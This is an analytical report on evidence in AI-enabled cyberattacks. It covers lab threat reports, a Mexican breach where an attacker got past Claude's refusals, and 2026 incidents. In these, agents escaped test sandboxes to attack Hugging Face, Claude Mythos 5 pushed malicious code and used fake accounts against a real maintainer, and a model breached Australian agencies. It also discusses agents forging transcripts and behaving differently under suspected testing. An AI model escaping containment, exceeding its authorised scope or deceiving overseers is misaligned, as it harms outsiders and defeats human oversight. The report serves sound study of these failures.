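| Route to the victims | Wi-Fi networks in hotels and similar venues | Companies that run hotel Wi-Fi |
| Malware | A program posing as "Cloud Sync Service" | A list that includes "CloudSyncSvc" |
| Role of AI | Supported "a significant portion" of the operations | Helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data |
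| Attribution | A sub-group of Midnight Blizzard | "Consistent with" reports linking the attackers to Midnight Blizzard |

The US and UK governments say that Midnight Blizzard belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

The matching details make it very likely that both companies were watching the same people. Because Microsoft examined the malware and the attackers' servers, it could also confirm that the programs were being used against real victims, which Anthropic could not establish from its logs alone.

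Agreement about who the attackers were is weaker evidence, because the two companies didn't work independently. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic cites Microsoft's report. The attribution also takes more than one step. Microsoft connects Storm-2945 to Midnight Blizzard through similar techniques and victims, and relies on the governments for the connection to the SVR. Anthropic adds that one operator spoke Russian and that the methods and targets fit Russian espionage. Microsoft also found similarities to an operation by Forest Blizzard, another group it tracks, but gave them less weight. The conclusion is plausible and much better documented than the one about GTG-1002.

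The same caution applies to AI's role, because the evidence in Microsoft's own analysis is modest. One malicious program contained consistent, descriptive comments explaining each coding decision, and Microsoft says only that the developer "might have" used AI to write it. Microsoft's firmer statement about AI's role in "a significant portion" of the operations may depend partly on what the labs told it.

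As far as the public knows, only Anthropic could see how the operators divided the work with Claude. The operators set up agents that checked whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. From outside, Microsoft saw the attackers rapidly changing one of their programs, which would fit such a system but could also be the work of a busy team of programmers.

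For this operation, Anthropic describes who did what instead of giving a percentage. A person chose each target, while scheduled programs renewed stolen access and collected victims' files without human involvement. A single figure would have hidden this difference. Anthropic also warns that an attack's autonomy doesn't determine its harm, since people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it reports.

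### When the account points to the wrong person

In several of the September cases, attackers used stolen keys, so an investigator who started with the account holder in the lab's logs could suspect the wrong person. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a victim's access key for AI services and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic presumably had to separate the attackers' requests from the owners' by their content and timing.

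A user can also be mistaken about which model answered. The group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. A customer who committed a crime might sincerely tell police that Claude had helped, but Anthropic would have no record of it. Conversely, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese labs Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own.

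At other times the logs contain personal details. Anthropic identified two members of the group it calls GTG-10007 as undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan, China. It knew that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

Identifying attackers doesn't establish whom they work for. Anthropic calls the students' operation espionage but names no agency that directed them. The group scanned foreign governments' networks, but the report says it concentrated its hands-on intrusions exclusively on victims inside China, which is an odd pattern for Chinese state spies. The students may have been practicing, stealing for money or working for someone else.

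### What 832 banned accounts can show

Individual cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, then matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

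Most attackers used Claude for preparation. Sixty-nine percent used it to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it for *lateral movement*, which means going from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second.

The 832 accounts are those that Anthropic detected and the researchers had enough detail to classify, so they aren't a random sample of attackers. They leave out attackers who escaped notice, and the data don't cover anything the accounts' users did with other labs' models. Someone who prepared an attack with Claude and carried it out with a model on their own computer would count as having used AI only for preparation.

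This also affects the trend. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. In this invented example, it explains all of it:

| | Attackers in each half | Caught in first half | Caught in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 300 | 60 | 150 |
| Lower risk | 700 | 140 | 140 |
| Share at higher risk | 30% | 30% | 52% |

The attackers do not change, but the lab now catches one in two of the more dangerous ones instead of one in five.

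The researchers offer some evidence that the change wasn't due only to better detection. In the second half of the year, attackers used Claude less for building tools and more for tasks that suggest they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. But the same pattern would appear if the system had become better at detecting live attacks.

The score adds its components together instead of multiplying them, so an account can score highly even if there is no known victim. The researchers chose this because they wanted to notice dangerous work before it hurt anyone, and they say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also found that lateral movement was the best marker of a high score, partly because their scoring gives that technique a heavy weight.

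GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its framework let Claude chain those techniques together. The catalogue of techniques has no entry for such a framework. If they are right, investigators who only count techniques will miss the attackers who depend most on AI. Investigators will need to reconstruct the order of events and who decided on each step.

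### The breach of Mexican government bodies

In February 2026 an investigation from outside the labs produced the kind of record that critics had wanted from Anthropic. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was searching for publicly exposed evidence of hackers' activity when it found a collection that included long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the conversations described break-ins at Mexican government bodies, beginning in December 2025. Gambit said the attacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

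The material came from servers that the attacker controlled. According to Check Point Research, it contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI had carried out, spread over 34 sessions. The commands make up 83 percent of the combined total, which is within the range Anthropic gave for AI's share of the work in the GTG-1002 attacks. But similar percentages can come from very different ways of working. This attacker kept giving instructions, with an average of 32 prompts per session, while GTG-1002's operators stepped in four to six times per campaign.

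The record also shows that Claude objected to requests to delete logs and hide command history, calling them "red flags" in what the attacker had presented as authorized testing. The attacker then changed approach and got past the refusal. A summary that mentioned only the refusal or only the later help would have been misleading.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and confirmed some of them. It disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. A representative said that the attacker had kept probing until Claude's safeguards failed, and that Claude still refused some requests afterwards. Files on a criminal's server could be incomplete or forged, but Anthropic could compare them with its own logs. It is unclear whether the company had noticed the attacker before Gambit came forward.

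Anthropic's confirmation is good evidence that the attacker used Claude and, in general terms, of what Claude produced. It doesn't establish what the attacker stole, and some of the supposed victims disputed the claims. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached it. SC Media reported that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. These responses aren't conclusive, because an organization may have missed the signs of a breach and has a reputation to protect. Claude's reports aren't conclusive either, since GTG-1002 showed that it can report successes that never happened. The best test would be to compare the recovered files with the agencies' own records, which would require their cooperation.

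Gambit asked Dragos, a company that specializes in protecting industrial equipment, to examine the part of the breach that involved a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. It calls Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion. The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified a server on the office network as a possible route to the utility's control systems and judged it a valuable target. Claude then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the control systems.

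This is unusually clear evidence that an AI system influenced an attacker's choice of target, even though the attempt failed. Dragos judged that Claude introduced no new techniques and mainly saved time, cutting tool-building from days or weeks to hours. Neither company could identify the attacker, even with the complete conversations.

Commercial interest is a concern here too. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and Dragos sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. Dragos's analysis is only a partial check on Gambit's, because both companies worked from the same recovered files. The two companies' account is still easier to trust than Anthropic's on GTG-1002, because a lab with its own copy of the conversations confirmed an important part of it.

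Gambit and OpenAI still disagree about ChatGPT's role. Gambit said the attacker asked it for help moving through networks and estimating the chance of detection, and Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written it up in Spanish. OpenAI said it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused. Both could be right if OpenAI meant only the requests it recognized as violations, since sorting data into a report may look harmless when nothing shows that the data is stolen. Somebody would have to compare OpenAI's logs with the files from the attacker's server to settle the matter.

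### When nobody finds the conversations

Security firms can rarely read attackers' conversations with AI models, so they usually have to infer AI use from the attack itself. In October 2025 the security company Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity cautioned that no single piece of evidence could prove this and relied on the combination of the group's senseless decisions, its fast pace and the variety of its campaigns. Unlike Anthropic a month later, Volexity published indicators of compromise.

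Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used similar reasoning about intrusions in Mexico and Brazil in 2026. In the Mexican case, the attackers ran a series of numbered scripts, each apparently fixing a fault in the one before. Unit 42 considered this consistent with asking a model for help. It is equally consistent with a person fixing their own mistakes, since programmers numbered their drafts before AI models existed. A better clue was a program for chatting with AI models, installed on a server the attackers used in the operation.

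Unit 42 also says that researchers could see the attackers' prompt history on the exposed server, but it quotes no prompts. Any prompts it has would be far better evidence than the scripts, because they would show what the attackers asked for and which fixes came from a model.

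## What changes when AI agents carry out the attack themselves?

In the cases so far, a person wanted something harmful done and used AI to do it. In the summer of 2026, two labs and a government institute disclosed intrusions that nobody had ordered. Agents had carried them out while working on other tasks. Most of the four claims are of little use in such cases, because no offender used or relied on the AI, and the attack would not have happened without the agent. Investigators instead want to know why the agent acted and who is answerable for it.

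Investigators also have the lab's *transcript* of a run, which contains the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Detectives have no such record for a human suspect. But the company that holds the transcripts often also built the agent and set it to work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret piece of text, the *flag*, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately inside their test environments. Many got out, found one another and began communicating on an improvised message board. On 11 July hundreds of them attacked the hosting service Hugging Face and reached some of its private databases and code. Hugging Face shut out the remaining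 agents on 13 July.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

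### What the investigators could see

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the evidence. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

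The investigators also had to find out whether they had all the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection.

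Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly too confident, since the 95 percent confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95 percent. The check was still very useful, because without it their description of the attack would have relied on less than a third of the evidence, which the company under investigation had selected.

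### How they counted 1,200 and 700

Three reviewers had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long. They couldn't read them all in that time, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript and flag passages that showed certain kinds of behavior. The reviewers then read some of the flagged passages.

The figure of 1,200 is fairly reliable because it closely matches the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI found with a simple text search for the message board. The figure of 700 depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment and on a broad definition of joining in. It includes agents that did something clearly useful to the attack, such as looking for exposed passwords, even if they never got into Hugging Face's systems.

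When GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed the agents' transcripts, it missed several entries that agents had forged in their own transcripts, although the forgeries that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked for a second analysis, which suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

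GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. They could have reduced the risk of missing a lie by giving a sample of the transcripts to another company's model and reading the passages where the two models disagreed.

### Why did the agents attack?

Early reports said that the agents wanted to steal answers to the test, as in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored it. To find this out, they had AI label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

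| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or reach it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the practice program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are nearly tied, but when the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60 percent and solutions or other runs for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents that started the attack may also have had different reasons from those that joined at its peak. The search for a way in apparently began with an agent that was trying to see another model's attempts at a similar test.

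The agents' behavior is better evidence than the labels. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed that the scoring would check whether they had used the specified flaw. Using that flaw was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the flag, in case its appearance in their transcripts disqualified them. Agents that only wanted the answer would have had no reason to give this warning, but it fits the scoring explanation well.

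OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flag. The best test of motive would be to run the same agents again and tell them that only the flag counts. If the scoring explanation is right, most of them should submit it and stop pursuing Hugging Face. The investigators could not try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, which was a sensible precaution.

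A misunderstanding of the task is a poor explanation for the attack. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. The investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

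### Replaying an attack on a real programmer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the kind of experiment that METR could not. AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking skill. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents had acted without permission against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The code was never accepted, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

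Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI's technical report from August, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that they were real. If the model attacked because it mistakenly believed they weren't, better information should have prevented the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a replay. During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work because the full record is too long to keep. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another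 AI system invented the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

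So an explicit order had a large effect, unlike information about the victim, which had no visible effect. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when the model answers a direct question. They also suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

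Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments of this kind than any other model in the study, and all of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The comparison between models is good evidence because they all had the same information and some less capable models made fewer errors. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence because the maintainer was a real person, so a model would need bad arguments mainly to reach the opposite conclusion. Researchers could repeat the test with a simulated maintainer and see whether Mythos 5 makes as many errors in the other direction.

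The model may also not have considered the victim. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Unlike a direct question, a hacking task doesn't make a model address that harm.

### How common is this behavior?

The replay started when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so it can't show how often the model reaches that point. In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

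To learn whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent had been failing at a hacking task and could attack an outsider to get ahead. They also recorded how often each model wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Wrote that results were fabricated |
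|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The incident was therefore not a fluke. However, low rates in the table don't always indicate restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle. The other models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

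### When a model suspects a test

A replay can overstate or understate the danger if the model suspects that it is being tested. A model that concludes that nothing around it is real may attack because nobody would get hurt. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent hard to interpret, although its attacks still broke its instructions. A model that suspects a test of its behavior, and not only of its hacking skill, may hold back and look safer than it is.

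Mythos 5 raised the second possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less. To see how much this could matter, suppose a model never attacks when it suspects such a test, and attacks in 61 percent of its other runs. Its overall attack rate would be 60 percent if it suspected a test in 2 percent of runs, but only about 1 percent if it suspected one in 98 percent, even though it would be just as dangerous when it suspected nothing.

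AISI's researchers say they can't tell how much of the real improvement comes from better training and how much from suspicion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Comparing a model's suspicious and unsuspicious runs would not separate the two, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. Logs of real work would be better evidence, though Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models write that they are in a simulation even during real use.

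### Is written reasoning evidence of motive?

For an investigator, an agent's motive is the goal that best predicts what it will do when circumstances change. Its chain of thought can suggest such a goal, and it helps that the model wrote it before acting, not as an excuse afterwards. But the chain of thought may leave out whatever actually drove the action. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on the statements of the models they investigated and have no clear way to verify them.

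Written reasoning therefore deserves more weight when it explains otherwise puzzling behavior, as the Hugging Face agents' assumption about scoring explains their warnings about the flag. Answers to an investigator's questions deserve less weight, since anyone who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have wrongly expected it to leave the maintainer alone.

### Australia learns of an intrusion months later

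Both of these incidents began with hacking tests, but a case from June 2026 suggests that agents may also attack outsiders when nobody has told them to hack anything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government bodies without permission during training. In the most serious instance, OpenAI had asked an internal test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model couldn't find the figures, so it broke into a Medicare statistics service and took internal files and login credentials.

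OpenAI discovered the activity only in mid-August, when it reviewed old training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It told two of the agencies on 10 September, a third on 18 September and the last on 24 September. Even the first two were told at least ten weeks after the intrusion and almost four weeks after OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have given an earlier warning.

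The delay mattered for both the investigation and security. OpenAI says that its models took no records about individual patients or crimes. The agencies' own server logs would be the best check on that statement, but an organization that doesn't know about an intrusion has no reason to preserve its logs or change stolen passwords.

### Can a lab investigate itself?

A lab has the most complete records, but it can overlook incidents even when it is looking for them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three intrusions by Claude models. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

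Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the search, but all four came from tests built by the same partner company, so it might still miss a different kind of incident.

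Outside investigators have no product to defend, but they may depend on the lab's goodwill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators say they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on its LessWrong page therefore went too far in objecting that OpenAI's power to redact meant that "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense". But the investigators admit that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but that report doesn't independently confirm METR's account because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work.

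AISI was outside Anthropic, but it was investigating an accident in its own test, so it had a reason to blame the model. Anthropic had a reason to blame the test. Both accounts are more believable because each organization conceded something against its own interest. AISI said that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behavior, since it had allowed internet access and turned off safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The agreement between the two accounts adds less, because the teams shared and discussed their findings.

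### Who is answerable?

Courts can't punish an agent, so responsibility has to fall on the people who trained it, gave it the task or ran the environment it escaped from. In AISI's incident, Anthropic had trained the agent, while AISI had given it the task and run the environment. In the four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. That false statement makes Claude's conduct easier to explain and shifts more of the blame to the people who prepared the tests.

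In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI filled all three roles, so the main question is what its staff knew. On 4 July, days before the attack, heavy agent activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. The company investigated, paused some tests, fixed a weakness that had let agents take control of the system, and approved a restart on 7 July. Researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. OpenAI therefore had some warning, but how much blame it deserves depends on whether the people who approved the restart knew about the message boards and what they did to keep the agents contained. The agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation.

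## When should a lab report a user to the police?

How much blame a lab deserves for an attack depends partly on what its staff knew beforehand. Sometimes staff read a user's alarming conversations months before an attack and have to decide whether to make a *referral*, an unrequested report to the police. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 over the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, and eight months later she shot and killed eight people.

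### From the ban to the lawsuits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. According to the letter, software detected Van Rootselaar's account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found that she had broken the rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

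| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags the account, staff review it, and the company bans it |
| 10 February 2026 | Van Rootselaar kills her mother and half-brother at home, five pupils and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself |
| 12 February | OpenAI begins contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
| After police release her name | OpenAI discovers that she had a second account and reports that too |
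| 24 February | Canadian ministers question OpenAI in Ottawa |
| 26 February | O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered it today |
| Spring | Chief executive Sam Altman apologizes to the town for not alerting police |
| By September | Survivors, families and the province are suing OpenAI |
| 3 December | A judge orders the release of most of her conversations on 8 December |

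Mother Jones (2026) cites a CBC report for the date of OpenAI's first contact with the RCMP. In a letter quoted by CP24, Altman said he was "deeply sorry".

OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed Van Rootselaar. O'Leary doesn't say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. If she already had it in June 2025, a search for her other accounts might have found it then. If she opened it later, the ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI found the account once it had her name, which suggests that something in the account identified her. The company might therefore have been able to connect the two accounts earlier.

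### Confirmed facts, leaks and logs

OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban, the decision not to refer her and the second account. It also said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), a news item on a Maryland state website. OpenAI has not confirmed what she wrote. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) states that OpenAI admitted she had been discussing the attack with ChatGPT, but O'Leary admitted in the letter only that the shooter had broken the usage policy.

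The Wall Street Journal first reported the debate inside OpenAI. According to a summary by Israel National News, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and some employees urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders decided against it. The victims' lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, but the company denies this. Internal messages could settle the dispute, while Van Rootselaar's chat logs can't because they record only her conversations with ChatGPT.

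Mother Jones published articles on Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT in September and November 2026. CP24 reports that the first described ChatGPT advising her on how to get around its own safeguards. The second, which quoted several unnamed sources, said that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a version published in The Tyee, quotes the chatbot telling her, "You can still be twisted." The judge who ordered the logs unsealed wrote that media coverage had already made many of the communications public, which suggests that the leaked conversations are at least partly genuine.

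The logs would be most useful if they showed the date and account for each of these exchanges. If Van Rootselaar discussed the device on the first account before the ban, OpenAI's reviewers may have seen evidence that she was acquiring the means for an attack. If she discussed it on the second, they could not have known about it in June 2025, and the failure was in not detecting that a banned user had opened another account. The judge excluded conversations about weapons and explosives from the release on 8 December, so the public may not be able to tell which account she used.

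### What changed in the threshold

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy post from April, describes how a case reaches the police:

1. Software scans conversations and flags some of them.
2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, and either dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on.
3. For the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using "structured criteria", which the post doesn't list.
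4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

Van Rootselaar's case passed the first two steps but stopped when the company decided she had not met the threshold, which required planning. A user who describes shootings for days without naming a target, a weapon or a date can alarm everyone who reads the conversation and still not meet that threshold.

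The revised threshold requires *risk*. O'Leary explains that users may not discuss the target, means and timing of violence with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI can now refer them anyway. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The change matters most for users like the second of these three invented ones:

| Invented user | Old threshold | Revised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Names a school, a gun and next Friday | Refer | Refer |
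| Describes shootings for days from the gunman's point of view and mentions a gun at home, but names no place or date | Ban | Probably refer |
| Asks for help with a novel about a shooting and attaches earlier chapters | No action | No action |

OpenAI's revised test still requires that a threat be "imminent", which is odd because Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the reviewers may have applied the old test correctly, in which case the test was at fault. OpenAI says the same conversations would meet the new test, so reviewers must now be reading the word more loosely or accepting weaker evidence of imminence.

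A strict reading would also exclude the offenders police have the most time to stop. Mother Jones cites a CNN report, based on court documents, about a boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. He had used ChatGPT for almost four months to prepare. For most of that time the attack wasn't imminent, but that would have been a good time to intervene.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today deserves some caution because the company made that judgment after it knew what Van Rootselaar had done. A fairer test would be to mix her June 2025 conversations with those of other flagged users, remove the details that identify her, and count how many reviewers refer her and how many of the other users they refer.

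It is also unclear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had begun refining them with experts "several months ago". But according to CP24, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had told his government that police would have learned of Van Rootselaar's activity if the changes had been in place before the killings. If OpenAI had already loosened its criteria before the killings, it could have applied them to users it had recently banned. A lab that changes its threshold has a list of people who narrowly missed the old one, and rereading those cases takes much less work than searching everyone's conversations.

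### What could a referral have changed?

Eby blamed OpenAI's decision not to call the police for "the devastation that I witnessed first-hand". This assumes that a call would have made a difference, which is as hard to prove as whether a chatbot's answer made one.

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Mother Jones reports that they had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, and that they had once confiscated guns from the home and later returned them. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization, had left school several years before the attack, and engaged heavily with violent material online. The earlier interventions did not prevent the attack, so another warning to police might not have either. The guns she used were not the ones police had returned, so investigators would also need to know whether officers could have found the guns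 she used if they had visited in June 2025.

The best argument that a referral would have helped is that OpenAI and the police each knew something the other didn't. OpenAI's staff had read her descriptions of shootings but knew little about her life. Police knew about the fire, and guns had been in the home, but they hadn't seen the conversations. Someone with both sets of facts would have had much more reason to worry than someone with only one.

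For a referral to prevent the attack, several things would have had to go right. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that police would connect it with their existing file, a 50 percent chance that they would then take some lasting step, such as removing guns or arranging treatment, and a 40 percent chance that this step would stop the attack. These numbers are invented, but together they give:

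0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

On these numbers, the shooting would probably have happened even if OpenAI had reported the user. But a 14 percent chance of saving eight people would save about one life on average, which is a lot for a single report. So Eby's claim can be too strong even if OpenAI made the wrong decision.

Better estimates would have to come from the police. The RCMP could say what its officers normally do with such reports, whether Van Rootselaar's file was still open in June 2025, and who would have received the referral. CP24 reports that police have her ChatGPT transcripts and that Eby expected them to become public through some kind of inquiry. An inquiry would need evidence from the police as well as from OpenAI to answer the question.

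### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the company made roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports that governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 14 per quarter. OpenAI now approaches the police about danger far more often than they approach OpenAI. The page also lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI sent to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the same six months, around 300 times the rate of its referrals to the police. Much abuse material is illegal whatever the user intends, and software can recognize copies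 of known images. Staff have to predict what a person will do before making a referral about violence.

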